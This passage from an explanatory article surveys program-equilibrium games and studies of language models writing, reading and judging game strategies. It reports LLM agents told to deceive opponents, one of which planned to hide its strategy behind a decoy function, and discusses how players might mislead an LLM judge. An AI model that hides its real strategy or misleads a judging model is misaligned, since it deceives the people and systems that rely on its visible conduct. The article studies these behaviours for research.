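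One commenter thought that the most ambitious entrants had concentrated on outwitting other complex programs and neglected the many simple ones. Other entrants made mistakes. One submitted his program even though he had noticed that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself.

The rules didn't reward cooperation much either. The prize depended only on ranking, so lowering a rival's score could be as useful as raising one's own. Programs also never played against copies of themselves, so a CliqueBot would have had no program to cooperate with.

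*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that a successor tournament in 2014 made simulation a built-in, protected feature of the programming language. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. One of them, DMRB, cooperated with SimHatingTitForTat until the last round and then defected. This is also the best reply to tit-for-tat for a player who knows which round is last.

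### Predicting what a program will do

Large language models can read a program without running it or proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well they do this on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library of Python programs and averaging 76 lines each. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked each prediction by running the program.

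To prevent the models from relying on names such as "TitForTat", Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also prepared a masked version of each program, without comments or recognisable class names, and an obfuscated version in which random strings replaced almost every name. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
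| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The names in the code had little effect on the best models, so they were mostly following its logic. Step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect, raising the accuracy of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

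The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 strategies that make random choices. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. A program that has a 5% chance of defecting in each round has a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds, so even a perfect reader would mispredict a single run 40% of the time.

These scores are also out of date, since much stronger models have appeared. The question itself is a more lasting limitation. The correct answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates, because neither defects first. A model could therefore score well without being able to tell a program that punishes defection from one that doesn't, which PrudentBot needs to do.

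If this accuracy carried over to a one-shot game, it would be more than enough to support cooperation. Suppose a program reads its opponent correctly 88% of the time, whether or not the opponent is cooperative. With 12% false alarms, it needs to catch at least 41% of defectors in the reference game, and it catches 88%. Two copies would therefore be in equilibrium and get 1.76 each. (This calculation is not from the paper.) But the library's authors weren't trying to fool the reader, whereas a player who wanted to defect would be.

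### Programs written in reply to each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write the programs. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, with one of three instructions:

- Selfish agents had to maximise their own score.
- Cooperative agents had to do the same as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming their opponent, but could defend themselves.
- Deceptive agents could mislead their opponent wherever this helped them.

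Each pair of agents wrote programs ten times in succession, and the researchers repeated every pairing ten times. Before writing, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the history of the game. The finished program also received the opponent's current code while it played.

The agents played two games. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scored 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and get 1 point for each coin they collect, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

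Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally earned most when their opponent was cooperative. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents in either game.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move, choose the best reply, and hide this strategy behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler rule. The program it wrote does look one move ahead, but it has no decoy function, and anyone who reads the main loop can see its strategy.

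The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less in later rounds, when the agents had already studied an earlier version. GPT-4o classified the agents' strategies and found that only 9.9% were unrelated to what the opponent had done before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation therefore came from repetition and would have been possible without visible code.

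To see which type would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into a matrix $A$ and applied the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is the share of the population with instruction $i$, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\big],$$

so a type grows when it earns more than the population average. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

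Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. However, they are equilibria only among three instructions, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no player could do better with any other program. Nobody searched for the best reply to the programs the agents wrote.

A smaller experiment comes closer to CliqueBot. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, even if it wasn't identical. In ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, a strategy that would produce much the same figures without comparing code.

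### Strategies written in prose

Glass argues that once a program uses a language model to interpret its opponent's code, the program itself adds little. His Open-Strategy Dictator Game, published in August 2026, therefore replaces programs with short texts. Each player submits one, and a language model reads both to determine what the first player's text implies.

One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Receiving $v$ units is worth $\ln(1+v)$, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. When two strategies have met in both roles, their payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

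| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| Player shares | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Player takes | 7.55 | 4.11 |

Sharing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43, about five times as much. In the reference game, the other player gains three times what the cooperating player loses.

Glass entered nine strategies, which together contain about 500 words. Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions.

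| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative strategies that don't share with selfish ones | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Other conditional cooperators | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
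| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Strategies that respond to the recipient in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

The top three are also the only strategies that are not weakly dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well against all nine and better against at least one. The top two are 0.05 apart, and changing a single decision would shift some strategy's score by at least 0.68, so their order means little.

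As a check, Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. A safety filter blocked eight of Fable's decisions, so Claude Opus 4.8 made those instead. Most disagreements were about how a strategy should judge another strategy's treatment of third parties.

Mirror's rule has the same circularity that troubled Rubinstein. When two Mirrors met, Claude resolved it in favour of sharing because it associated the text with tit-for-tat and regarded it as cooperative in spirit. Mirror's cooperation therefore depends on which reading the judge prefers, whereas FairBot's follows from Löb's theorem. Agreement between three models makes the result more reliable, but a judge with a different inclination could consistently choose mutual taking.

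Given Claude's reading, two Mirrors are in equilibrium, and they would remain so even if the judge often misread a deviating text. Suppose Row submits a text that takes from Mirror, and the judge mistakes it for one that shares with probability $m$. Row then expects $4.11+3.43m$, which exceeds the 6.87 from sharing only if $m$ is above about 80%. (This calculation is not from the paper.) None of the nine texts was written to mislead the judge, so the tournament doesn't show how often a player could mislead it.

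Two cooperative strategies can also punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous also shares with Selfish. Chivalry takes from any program that would take from Generous, so the two strategies take from each other. Yet each shares with itself and with Mirror, and neither shares with Selfish.

Glass modelled how the mix of strategies might change if players increasingly favoured the ones that earn more. With strong selection, 79.6% of 2,000 random starting populations ended up split equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. The other 20.4% became a mixture that included Chivalry and Generous but almost no Cooperation coalition. In both outcomes, nearly every player shares.

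The second outcome is stable only if the recipient of a share gains more than four times what the giver loses. In the reference game the recipient gains three times as much, so only the first outcome would be stable. If the recipient gains less than the giver loses, Selfish takes over.

A population of only Selfish is also a Nash equilibrium, since no strategy gets more than 4.11 against it. Glass sets this equilibrium aside because an author who thinks that any of the nine strategies might appear has a better choice than Selfish. The argument depends on which strategies that author considers possible. Chivalry, for example, follows the same rule as the 2013 sample entry and shares its weakness. It would share with a text that shared only with unconditional sharers and get nothing back, but no such text took part. Glass acknowledges that no strategy can dominate all conceivable ones.

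### Knowing only how similar the other player is

Suppose two programs see only a single number that measures how similar they are, and each cooperates if the number is high enough. They can be in equilibrium if any player who submits a defecting program lowers the number enough to lose the other's cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested how language models respond to such a number when they choose their actions directly.

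The researchers told each model how similar the other player's way of reasoning and reaching conclusions was to its own, for example 70%. They also told it that both players had received the same information and were independently trying to maximise their own points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they used, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They tested nine models at 11 levels of similarity and collected ten answers for each combination, so a cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of up to about 15 percentage points.

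Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, they behaved very differently from one another:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B defected at 0% similarity and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.
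- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose.

Many of the models' written explanations treat the score as the chance $s$ that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth $2s$ and defecting 1, so cooperation is better when $s$ is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues tested this by making the other player's cooperation more valuable, which lowered the threshold to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it didn't qualitatively change the models' choices.

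Other controls make the behaviour look less rational. When the researchers described the same scores as measures of how different the players were, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. When they said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, but at 100% similarity they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

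Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores for five of the models from 150 questions in each of four test sets. One method usually measured how often two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were, without seeing its own answers. The models then played each other knowing only the score, with these average payoffs:

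| Questions used for the score | Measured agreement | The models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality traits | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the expert questions differed so much that measured agreement led them to defect almost every time. When they judged the similarity themselves, they rated each other as very similar and so often cooperated, but these ratings were a poor guide to how the other model behaves.

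This cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium. The models choose after seeing the score, so a model that defects gains 1 without changing the score or the other player's choice, which makes its defection an undetectable deviation. A model that always defects, such as GPT-5.4 mini, gets a payoff of 3 whenever a high score leads its partner to cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues propose a different kind of equilibrium, in which a player who considers changing her strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability $s$. In this game, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when $s$ is above one half. The definition describes how several of the models reason, but someone who thinks her choice doesn't influence the other player will reject it and defect.

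Cooperation was also fragile with more players. In a three-player public goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a common fund, only one of the five models tested, Gemini, cooperated at high rates starting at a score of 60%.

### Whether the displayed strategy was the one that acted

None of these experiments let a player display one strategy and act on another. Glass's judge works out each decision from the submitted text, so a player who wants to act differently has to submit a different text. Kundu and colleagues showed the models scores that didn't describe their real partners, but the researchers, not the players, chose those scores. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents could keep their plans secret, but their opponents' programs received the code that actually ran.

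Of these tournaments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games came closest to a substitution, because an agent writes its program after reading its opponent's previous one, which the opponent may replace before they play. The program also receives the opponent's current code and can read it to avoid being misled. The deceptive program in the Coin Game never reads the current code. It predicts its opponent's moves from a rule based on the previous version, and would keep using that rule even if the opponent had abandoned it.
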